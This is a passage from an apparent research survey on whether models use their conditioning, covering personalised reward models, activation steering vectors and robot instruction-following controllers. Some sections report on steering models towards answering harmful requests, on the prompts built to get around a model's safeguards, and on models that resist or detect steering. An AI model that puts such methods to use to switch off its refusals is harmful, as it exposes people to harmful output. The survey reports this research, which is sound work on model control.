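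The test users also belonged to the same types as the training users, and their past choices came from a small survey. For UltraFeedback-P, Kim and Kim used 16 fixed comparisons, with at most eight in each user's history. An encoder might learn what particular answers to the survey imply without learning to infer preferences from other choices. A tester could check this by giving it comparisons from outside the survey.

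The reversal test is limited because reversing all of a user's choices produces a user who prefers the worse answer even when the other is better in every respect. An encoder could detect such a user but still fail to distinguish someone who values honesty from someone who values helpfulness. A stricter test would swap the profiles of two realistic users and measure how often the prediction changes on pairs of answers where the two users disagree.

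### Replacing the encoder with reward features

A reward model can represent users without an encoder or a penalty on z. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, gave an answer the score

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a feature of the answer that the model learns from many people's choices, and each w is the weight that one person gives to that feature. One feature might measure length, for example, with a positive weight for people who like long answers and a negative one for people who don't. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights change. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

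This design has the mirrored property by construction. Reversing every choice changes the sign of every difference between chosen and rejected answers, so the best-fitting weights also change sign. VPL-style collapse can't occur, because no penalty pulls the weights towards a common prior and the score is zero without them. The model can still fail to personalise if its features don't capture what people disagree about.

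Barreto and colleagues demonstrated that second kind of failure. They invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and tested 500 users who had not appeared in training. With ten comparisons from each new user, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. They also took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between people, and refitted its final layer for each user, but this did not improve its predictions. Its features apparently did not capture the differences between users, so changing their weights could not help.

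The comparison with VPL is less informative. Barreto and colleagues followed the UltraFeedback-P procedure as closely as they could and scored 61.61%, almost the same as the 61.49% that Poddar and colleagues reported. But they used a different language model, and both figures are for users whose choices were in the training data.

A more realistic test used eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on real people's preferences, in place of users. The researchers left one of these models out of training at a time, then gave the reward-feature model 50 of the held-out model's choices. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the ordinary model and the version with a refitted final layer. But each model used in place of a user averaged over many people, so their preferences probably differed less than those of individuals would.

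According to the theory in the same paper, collecting more comparisons from a fixed number of raters can't remove all of the error, because those raters may not represent everyone else. For a given data-collection budget, the bound on the error is lowest when the comparisons come from as many people as possible.

### Profiles written as text

Most assistants store information about a user as text, in a saved note or in earlier conversations. A tester can read and change this profile directly, but the assistant can still ignore it. Barreto and colleagues also put each new user's ten choices in the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and both models predicted further choices no better than chance. These were 2024 models and the invented preferences were unnatural, so the result may be weak evidence of how current assistants handle ordinary requests.

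*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary requests with a benchmark called RealPref. It has 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that appear in conversations with an assistant and three more that a reader could infer from those. A typical answer to the final question would be wrong. For example, when a user who finds gym routines monotonous asks for ways to stay active, an assistant that ignores the preference will probably suggest the gym.

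Such questions are easier to interpret than ones where the usual answer suits the user, but they are only half of a swap test. The other half would be the same question from a user who loves gym routines. The preferences should also rule out some answers. Someone who merely enjoys jazz may be happy with a suggestion of rock, so an assistant that ignores the preference has not clearly failed.

RealPref presents each question in three formats. The multiple-choice version was too easy to guess. In the gym example, three options involve regular workouts and the fourth is community dance events, so a model with no information about the user can still spot the right answer. When the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores were typically closer to chance. Models differed most clearly in their open-ended answers, where GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did much better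 than the other five, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. The alignment score is the best guide to whether the preference changed the advice. An answer that never mentions the preference gets only 1 for awareness, even if every suggestion respects it.

Scores fell when users hinted at a preference instead of stating it, and when the conversation grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At 142,000 tokens, models did worse when most of the unrelated conversation came after the preference than when it was spread through the history. Scores fell most for the two GPT-5 models. The weaker models' scores changed less, probably because they made little use of the preferences to begin with, so a smaller decline is not necessarily a sign of robustness.

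The simplest fix was to add a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's past preferences. For the GPT-5 models at 142,000 tokens, this reminder was about as effective as giving worked examples or retrieving the five most relevant turns. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best.

The reminder also helped with inferred preferences. With it, all five of the other models scored higher on these than on the original preferences without it. Inferring a preference should be harder, so these models evidently could use the information but often didn't unless reminded. These results come from single runs with synthetic users and conversations. A reminder may also encourage an assistant to mention preferences irrelevant to the request, which *BenchPreS* (2026) tests for and a later section covers.

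## Steering vectors

The profile vectors in the previous section came from an encoder trained together with the model that used them. A developer usually calculates a steering vector after training and adds it to the finished model.

### Making a vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to write more formal letters. They run the model on a set of formal letters and a set of informal ones, record the activations at one layer, and average each set. The steering vector v is the formal average minus the informal average. When the model writes a new letter, the developer replaces the activation h at that layer with

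h + αv

where α is the strength. If activations contained only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for formal letters and (1, 2) for informal ones, v would be (2, −1). At a strength of 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) would become (3, 1.5). Real activations contain thousands of numbers.

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common but keeps every average difference between them. If the formal letters are also longer, the vector may also make the model's letters longer. To limit such side effects, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used pairs with the same question but different answers. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one.

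About 150 pairs are often enough to determine a steering vector's direction. Braun's 2026 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors made from 150 pairs with vectors made from 500. For most of the 36 behaviours, their cosine similarity was above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The 150 pairs came from the same 500, so the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be with fresh data.

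### Why a weak effect means less here

Language models see instructions in their training data, and a guard model may train on thousands of written rules. If such a model ignores its instructions or rules, its training probably failed to teach it to follow them. A steering vector is usually absent from training, so the model had no chance to learn to follow it or ignore it. The argument about redundant conditioning doesn't apply either, because the training data contained no vector that the main input could have made redundant.

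A weak effect may instead mean that the vector is too short, that the developer added it at the wrong layer, or that the contrasting examples didn't isolate the intended behaviour. The model may also not represent the behaviour as a single direction. Most of these are faults in the vector, so a developer should try a better one before retraining the model.

### Strength, individual examples and random vectors

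Testing a steering vector at one strength is not enough, because its effect is far from proportional to the strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that in a simplified model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength α increases. Experiments on real language models mostly gave the same shape. A test at only a low strength may therefore show little effect, even if the vector would start to work at a slightly higher one.

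When the steering strength α is small, the model's prediction loss on ordinary text rises in proportion to α², so doubling α roughly quadruples the increase. At extreme strengths, the added vector αv is much larger than the original activation, and the next-token probabilities depend on the vector but no longer on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then choosing the strength below it that best expresses the concept within a fixed limit on lost quality.

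The tester should plot individual examples as well as the mean, because the mean can hide cases where the vector makes the desired answer less likely. For example, if a vector raises the log odds of the desired answer by 1 in two thirds of cases and lowers them by 0.5 in the rest, the mean gain is still 0.5.

Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so the test also needs random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and keeps them the same across prompts and answer formats. Five are too few for a simple ranking test, which needs at least 19 random vectors to reach a p-value of 0.05. It also helps to include a vector for an unrelated behaviour, rescaled to the same length, because a random direction may have little to do with anything the model represents.

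Steering experiments also need to control for the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses an index that compares a steering vector's effect with that of random vectors. The average score was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. Perhaps the vectors had captured the label as well as the behaviour, and the two effects cancelled out when the labels were reversed. Someone who tested only the original format would have attributed the whole effect to the behaviour.

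*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a further check, which is to scale the vector to the size of the change in activations that a real change of context produces. If a vector works only at many times that size, its success is weak evidence about how the model normally produces the behaviour.

### How reliable steering is

Braun and colleagues made steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 new questions. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. Each raised the log odds of the desired answer on average, and none was clearly best.

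But in about a third of cases, steering moved the log odds the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% (chance level), depending on the behaviour. A move the wrong way does not always change the answer, since the desired answer may still be the more likely one.

The best predictor of successful steering was how similar the activation differences were across training pairs. Each pair gives one difference, and the steering vector is the average of them all. This average describes most of the differences if they point in similar directions, but they cancel out if half point the opposite way. Behaviours whose differences had a higher cosine similarity with the average showed larger effects and fewer moves in the wrong direction. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector. A developer can calculate both measures from the training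 pairs before steering the model.

The size of the differences is a less certain predictor of steering success. Braun found that they tended to be larger for behaviours that were easier to steer, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between size and success across 50 behaviours. The results may differ because Braun measured changes in the log odds of fixed answers, while the second study scored how strongly a trait appeared in the model's responses. The evidence for directional agreement is also limited, as it comes from multiple-choice questions put to one model from 2023.

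Steering vectors for the same behaviour can point in very different directions. Braun and colleagues made vectors from different prompt styles that performed about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07.

### Which parts of attention carry the effect

A steering vector can change an attention head's scores, which determine where the head attends, or its values, which hold the information it collects. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, investigated which of these a refusal vector acts through. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, both towards refusing harmless requests and towards answering harmful ones.

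To isolate the effect of the attention scores, they ran each model without steering, saved its scores, and used them in the steered run. The vector could then affect everything except where the model attended. They did the same for the values. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values in one and to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the other.

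| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.8% |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct contribution to feed-forward layers | 45.2% |

The refusal vector therefore worked mainly by changing what information the attention heads passed on, though the feed-forward layers also contributed a lot. (The losses overlap, so they do not add up to 100%.) Attention scores would be a poor way to check whether such a vector is working. By contrast, methods that boost attention to a fading system prompt do act on the scores.

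Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors made by three methods. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Two vectors can point in quite different directions and still act through the same parts of the model, so a tester should compare their effects on the output as well as their directions. All of these results concern refusal, which is unusually easy to steer, and other behaviours may work differently.

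### When a model recovers in the middle of an answer

Sometimes a vector takes effect and the model then corrects itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this Endogenous Steering Resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally representing one recognisable thing.

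In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Although the steering continued throughout, it then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, or 3.8% of the total. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. The count misses responses that drifted back to the subject without an explicit restart. Recoveries were most common at strengths slightly below the one that typically ruined the first attempt. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive to recover.

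The researchers then found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers shuffled among the questions. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5% and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries, while zeroing the 26 also reduced them on 20 new questions. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but about three quarters of the repeated attempts still happened without them.

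Other controls tested whether the model was reacting to the vector or to its own off-topic text. Without steering, it never restarted in 7,892 responses. But when the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. Off-topic text alone can therefore prompt a restart, and the vector seems to make one less likely.

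What happens after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how relevant the text was while steering continued:

- With no earlier text to build on, the steered model scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, it scored 30.4.
- The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5.

On-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to the vector, or just because the correction's wording helps more than an ordinary passage does.

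When testing a vector, it helps to read whole responses, because a score for the first sentence would miss a later recovery, and a score for the whole response might show a weak effect even if the vector worked at first. A system prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of repeated attempts to 31.7%. Such an instruction helps when the vector is a distraction, but it could also interfere with a vector that a developer added for safety.

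### Noticing a vector is not resisting it

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found that models that can detect steering are worse at resisting it. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it represented. The best model detected most vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, and none of the models raised false alarms on unsteered inputs. They also tested one model with random vectors of equal length, and it usually did not mistake them for concepts.

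Yet the trained models were generally easier to steer than the originals, both towards wrong factual answers and towards complying with harmful requests. Part of the difference on factual questions arose because strong steering often reduced the original models to gibberish, which does not count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The fine-tuning had also weakened refusals before any steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suggest that the signal behind the model's report does not affect how it computes its answer. Whatever the cause, a tester should not treat a model's report that it has been steered as evidence that the steering failed.

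### Training while a vector is applied

If a developer applies a steering vector during training, the model can learn to counteract it. A weak effect after training may then be a result of that learning.

Developers can train this way to keep a model from picking up a bad trait from its data, adding a vector for the trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. The model scored about 92 out of 100 for malice when trained without the vector, and about 33 when trained with it at a strength of 2.

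They also measured how far the model's activations pointed along the vector after it was removed. Compared with the original model, the figure was 5.7 higher after ordinary fine-tuning but 7.0 lower after fine-tuning with the vector, because the weights had come to offset it.

The reason follows from how the training loss L changes with the strength:

dL/dα = Σ gₜ · v

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at token t, and the sum runs over all tokens where the developer adds the vector. If the sum is negative, moving the activations further along v would lower the loss, so training strengthens the trait. If it is positive, the vector has moved the activations too far, and training pushes them back. In this experiment the loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, so a strength of 2 was well past the minimum.

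Adding a random vector of the same length also made training produce a push in the opposite direction, but the model still acquired 98% of the trait. An offset therefore doesn't protect a model unless it is in a relevant direction. Even then, it explains only part of the protection. When Grant and colleagues removed the push along the trait vector in a shorter experiment, the malice score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the 90 of an unprotected model. The protection also had a drawback. When every malicious answer was in capital letters, the model trained with the vector wrote only about half its text in capitals, compared with nearly all of it without the vector.

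Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found that training a model with a steering vector applied can make that vector less effective. They applied a refusal vector while training models on preferred responses, then measured refusals at different vector strengths. The vector had less effect on these models than on models trained in other ways. A new vector calculated from the trained model was also weaker than expected, but by less, so a shift in the direction that represents refusal can explain only part of the loss. Applying the vector to the rejected responses instead preserved more of its effect.

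Developers can also train a model to ignore a vector selectively. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) describes adding vectors of random strength during training and penalising any change from the original model's output. After this training, ordinary answers kept their quality under steering. Steering still had a strong effect on prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, although the training could in principle have made the vectors useless for every purpose.

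Later training can weaken steering even if it never involves adding a vector. Some developers build the vector's effect permanently into the weights, but according to *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), later fine-tuning can undo much of the change in behaviour while leaving the edit to the weights almost intact. Developers therefore need to test behaviour again even if the edit is still there. After any further training, a developer who adds vectors at run time should plot effect against strength again, using both the old vector and a newly calculated one. If only the new one works, replacing the vector is enough. If neither does, the model may have learned to offset the behaviour itself, and a longer vector will probably reduce quality more than it improves steering.

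## Language instructions and goals in robot controllers

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect words with pictures. They add an action head, a network that produces movements, and then train the combined model to imitate recordings of people operating a robot.

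Many recent controllers produce movements by flow matching. π0.5, a controller from Physical Intelligence, for example, starts with random numbers in place of its next few movements. It predicts how to change these numbers and adjusts them a little each time, until they describe a usable motion. The robot carries out some of the movements, takes new pictures and plans again. The starting numbers don't depend on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the robot only through the predicted changes.

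Operators usually record the same task many times in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in the picture almost always means that the instruction is to open it. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this redundancy in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. Once the scene was known, the uncertainty about the task was only 0.88 bits on average. Nearly all of that comes from LIBERO Goal, one of the four parts, in which ten tasks share a scene. Ten equally likely tasks have 3.32 bits of uncertainty, which adds 0.83 bits to the average over four parts. In the other three parts, the scene almost always reveals the task, so by the bound explained earlier, which *APT* (2026) also derives for robots, a controller can gain little from reading the instruction.

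### Training without the instruction

In three experiments, Lian and colleagues trained controllers with the instruction hidden. The first was the test described earlier, on 24 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. The controller trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, against 47.8% for the one trained with them, a difference that could be chance at 50 attempts per task. Some groups of tasks showed larger differences. On the six tasks that involve putting something away and closing the door or drawer, the controller without instructions did slightly better (54.0% against 50.3%). On the four that involve moving something off a plate, it did much worse (42.0% against 58.5%).

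The second experiment used LIBERO.

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A robot that picked one of LIBERO Goal's ten tasks at random and performed it perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, about as often as the controller did without instructions.

The third experiment used two large collections of real recordings from varied settings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the recordings, the controller without instructions almost never succeeded, whereas the ordinary one succeeded 55.2% of the time. Training loss was therefore a poor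 guide to performance in new scenes. This result is weaker evidence that ordinary controllers ignore their instructions, since training with instructions evidently made a large difference.

### How LangForce works

Lian and colleagues' repair, LangForce, trains the controller to act both with and without the instruction. It adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the vision-language model's input, and passes only their internal states to the action head. Tokens can attend only to what comes before them, so the position of the queries determines what information they receive:

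- In the first branch, the order is images, queries, instruction. The queries have access only to the images.
- In the second branch, the order is images, instruction, queries. The queries have access to both.

The action head learns to reproduce the recorded movement from either branch, with the second counting for 70% of the movement loss. Movement errors in the first branch update only the action head, so they don't teach the vision-language model to rely on the images alone. When the robot is running, it uses only the second branch.

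LangForce also adds a log-likelihood-ratio term to the training objective. If x is the images, c the instruction and y the movement, Bayes' rule gives

ln p(y|x,c) − ln p(y|x) = ln p(c|x,y) − ln p(c|x)

The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the movement. If a scene allows ten equally likely tasks and the movement reveals which one the robot is doing, the value is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the robot moves the same way whatever the instruction, the value is zero.

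The term LangForce actually uses is an approximation. It replaces the movement with the queries from the first branch and rewards the model when those queries help it predict the instruction. But the queries depend only on the images, so in principle they can't add any information about the instruction beyond what the images already provide. It is therefore unclear whether the term works for the reason given.

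LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The action queries alone reached 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training method. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real robot arm using LangForce picked up the right vegetable and put it in place in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the ordinary controller. With a block whose colour was not in the training data, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts and the ordinary controller in 2.

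A less convincing piece of evidence comes from testing how well each model could predict LIBERO Goal's instructions from the images. Lian and colleagues found a loss of 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the ordinary controller, and they take the higher loss as a sign that LangForce was no longer guessing the task from the scene. But there are only ten possible instructions, so a good model's loss would be about 2.3 nats for a whole instruction. Both models averaged far more than that on each token, so both were bad at predicting the text.

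### Asking for a different task in a familiar scene

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a swap test on trained controllers. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's scenes but changes the instruction to a different task that is possible there, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background in training. Some of its 50 tasks involve objects that the controllers never saw while learning LIBERO. The researchers recorded how often the robot completed the requested task and how often it completed the familiar one instead. The table also includes their ablation test, which removed the instruction from the ordinary LIBERO tasks.

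| Controller | Ordinary task, instruction removed | New instruction: requested task | New instruction: familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

With their normal instructions, all three controllers completed at least 94% of the ordinary tasks. Given an instruction for a different task, π0 completed the familiar task almost five times as often as the requested one. From the ablation test alone, π0 seems to depend heavily on its instruction, but removing the instruction may have disrupted it only because the input was unusual.

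Lack of skill explains only part of the failure. In one part of the benchmark, removing the object used in the familiar task raised average success at the requested task from 20% to 40%.

Fang and colleagues' fix, Counterfactual Action Guidance, uses the guidance formula from the section on system prompts but applies it to movements instead of words. For example, if the arm would move 2 cm to the left without the instruction and 1 cm to the left with it, it moves 0.5 cm to the left at a guidance scale of 1.5 and 1 cm to the right at a scale of 3. The prediction without the instruction can come from the same controller or from a second one trained only on images.

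For π0.5, guidance from the same controller raised success at the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8%, and guidance from a second controller raised it to 21.7%. Completion of the familiar task fell by more, from 60.9% to 43.5% and 36.2% respectively, so guidance often prevented the familiar task without leading to success at the requested one. With OpenVLA-OFT, guidance from the second controller almost halved completion of the familiar task, but the requested task still succeeded only 2.1% of the time.

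Fang and colleagues also tried hiding the instruction in some training examples, as Ho and Salimans had done with image categories. π0.5's success rate at the requested task fell from 24.4% to 3.7% in one part of the benchmark, even with guidance. Examples without an instruction probably taught the controller to choose the familiar task based on the scene.

A few extra demonstrations can help more than guidance. In each scene, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and up to two of each alternative task on a real robot. The table gives total successes on four alternative tasks, each attempted ten times.

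| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

### Choosing between the two repairs

LangForce requires retraining, while the simpler form of guidance works with a finished controller.

| | LangForce | Guidance from the same controller | Guidance from a second controller |
|---|---|---|---|
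| What it needs | The training data and the ability to retrain | A controller that can run without an instruction | Training data for the second controller |
| Extra training | A full training run with two branches | None | About 3 hours on eight H100 GPUs for LIBERO |
| Time to plan each block of movements | No increase | From 80 to 127 milliseconds | From 80 to 133 milliseconds |
| Memory | No reported increase | 8.5 GB, unchanged | From 8.5 to 16.5 GB |

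A developer who can't retrain the controller can try guidance first, but has to check that familiar tasks still work. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed that same-controller guidance helped π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, raising success across three of the four parts from 12.3% to 17.9%. But success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. Fang and colleagues, who used a second controller with their real robot, had reported no such loss on familiar tasks.

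Neither repair helped on RoboFollow, whose scenes each allow between 4 and 16 tasks. Guo and colleagues scored whether the robot attempted the right action on the right object, separately from whether it succeeded. In one scene with 16 tasks, π0.5 scored 93.6% on its training tasks. A guidance scale of 1.2 lowered this to 55.9%, and 1.5 lowered it to 43.6%. LangForce scored 65.1% on the same tasks, and the ordinary version of its controller scored 67.9%. On new combinations of familiar words, LangForce scored 18.6% and the ordinary version scored 31.1%.

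Guo and colleagues attribute the failure of guidance to the number of tasks each scene allows. Guidance subtracts the prediction the controller makes without an instruction. That prediction is stable when a scene suggests one task, but when the scene allows 16, it is a guess among them, and subtracting it mostly adds noise. Guidance is therefore best suited to controllers whose training scenes had one task each.

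### When the instruction recalls a memorised movement

Training on scenes with several tasks forces a controller to use its instruction, but the controller may treat the instruction as a label for a memorised movement. In RoboFollow's scene for spatial relations, π0 scored 98.2% on its training tasks and 0.0% with the same instructions after the researchers swapped the objects' positions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GR00T-N1.6 got only 5% of colour instructions right when guessing would give 50%. A score so far below chance means that the instruction strongly affected the model's movements, but the model had learned to move down whenever it read "red", wherever the red object was.

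Zhang and colleagues distinguished these two faults in six controllers by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two others still went to where the scene's original task had taken them, so the instruction made little difference. π0, π0-FAST and, usually, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training, even though something else was now there.

The researchers then traced how the instruction affected π0.5's movements. It can do so indirectly, by changing how the model processes the image, or directly, without going through the image. When they moved the requested object, the robot reached for it in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the indirect route reduced that number to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the object in 199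 of 200 trials. The model used the indirect route to locate the object and the direct route to recall its old position.

Ordinary guidance amplifies both routes, which can strengthen the wrong behavior. After the researchers moved a can of alphabet soup, π0.5 reached for the soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and only 5 with guidance. It mostly grabbed the butter that was now where the soup had been.

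Zhang and colleagues' alternative amplifies the indirect route and suppresses the direct one. Success with moved objects in one part of the benchmark rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they chose how strongly to amplify and suppress the routes using some of the starting positions that were also in the final test. The method also can't help when the controller fails to locate the object at all, as with a bottle of barbecue sauce.

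Better training data can address the same fault. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found that π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. They then trained it on matched pairs like those in the section on guard models, but kept the instruction the same and changed the scene. Success after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. A real robot trained on the same number of demonstrations succeeded with objects in new positions in 35 of 40 attempts, up from 3.

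The pairs have to look different to the camera. One early version mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the controller could not tell which movement to make.

Lian and colleagues recommend collecting scenes that allow several tasks. Chen and colleagues' results suggest also recording each instruction with several arrangements of the objects. Doing both would give training data the structure of a crossed test.

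### Instructions about how to do a task

An instruction can also specify how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts from five controllers, including LangForce, and repeated them with either a written correction or one with its meaning reversed. None of the controllers did clearly better with the real correction than with the reversed one, and just retrying with a different random seed worked better than either.

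Park and colleagues suspected the cause was that each recording had a single, unchanging instruction. They kept the recordings but added a description of the movement in each segment, such as moving left. After training with these descriptions, the controllers moved further in the stated direction in about 84% of trials, compared with 53% after the same amount of training without them (chance is 50%). Task success did not consistently improve. The controllers also failed to follow kinds of instruction that were rare in the new descriptions, such as which end of an object to grasp.

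*π0.7* (2026) describes a controller trained with more kinds of conditioning, including detailed instructions, information about each recording and generated images of the next subgoal. Testers can check whether the robot follows a goal image by starting it twice from the same position, each time with a different image. The two goals should require different first movements, so that a failure to follow the image shows up before the robot has time to make other mistakes.

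### Asking for a particular score

Some controllers receive a target score instead of an instruction. The best known is the Decision Transformer, from 2021. It learns from recorded attempts at a task, and its input at each step includes the return-to-go, which is the total reward the attempt earned from that step on. After training, a user replaces this number with the return they want. A high target should produce the controller's best performance, and a lower target should produce a correspondingly weaker one.

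The usual benchmark sets only a very high target return and reports the score, so it can't show whether the target had any effect. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tried targets across the whole range and ran each controller 30 times per target. They measured the typical gap between the requested and achieved scores (the root mean squared error), on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

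In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, changing the target made almost no difference to several controllers. On one dataset, the Decision Transformer had a benchmark score of 42.6 and an error of 29.2. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a controller that scores 43 whatever the target has an error of about 30, so the Decision Transformer's error was about what it would be if it ignored the target completely.

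Methods that push the controller towards the most valuable actions can make this worse. Across nine datasets, one such method, QT, averaged a benchmark score of 90, compared with 76 for the Decision Transformer. But its tracking error averaged 34.2, compared with 21.4, because it aimed for a high return even when the user asked for a low one.

Part of the cause may be that the target is redundant. If the animal has been running fast for several steps, its recent movements already suggest that the attempt will earn a high return, so the target adds little. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, point to another cause: some returns are rare in the data, so the controller has few examples of how to achieve them.

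Yang and Zhang's repair uses a second network to estimate the return that will follow each action. During training, they raise or lower the target and penalise the controller if the estimated return moves in the opposite direction. This reduced the average tracking error to 9.0. It also let a controller trained on ordinary running data hold particular speeds much better than the earlier target-conditioned methods did. But the penalty is zero if the action doesn't change, so it can't by itself correct a controller that ignores the target. The pair loss for guard models avoided this problem by requiring a minimum difference.

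Pei and colleagues' method checks actions while the controller is running. It generates several candidate actions from slightly different targets, estimates the return for each, and chooses the one whose estimate is closest to the requested return. This can work only if the candidates include a suitable action and the estimates are accurate. If the controller produces nearly the same action for every target, choosing among the candidates makes little difference.

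A weak response to the target is not always a fault. No controller can reach a return that the task doesn't allow, and if actions have little influence on the outcome, asking for a better outcome should change little. Some high returns in the data may be due to luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier work in which controllers favoured gambles over reliable choices when asked for very high returns. Testers should therefore use targets that a skilled controller can reach consistently.

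Some controllers also take a limit on safety costs, such as the number of collisions. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the actual costs are often above or below the limit, so one controller may break it while another is far too cautious. A developer should measure the actual cost at several settings before relying on such a limit.

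## Context that a model should ignore

Models can also change their output in response to context they should ignore. An assistant might abandon a correct answer because the user writes "I believe the answer is B" without giving a reason. A guard model might reverse its verdict because someone reworded a rule. An assistant might also bring up a user's divorce in a reply about tyre pressure.

A test containing only these cases can't identify a good model, because a model that ignores all context never changes its answer and gets a perfect score. A model that reacts to everything can also score well on flip rate alone, so measuring selectivity requires both cases where the context should change the answer and cases where it shouldn't.

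### Training models to ignore hints

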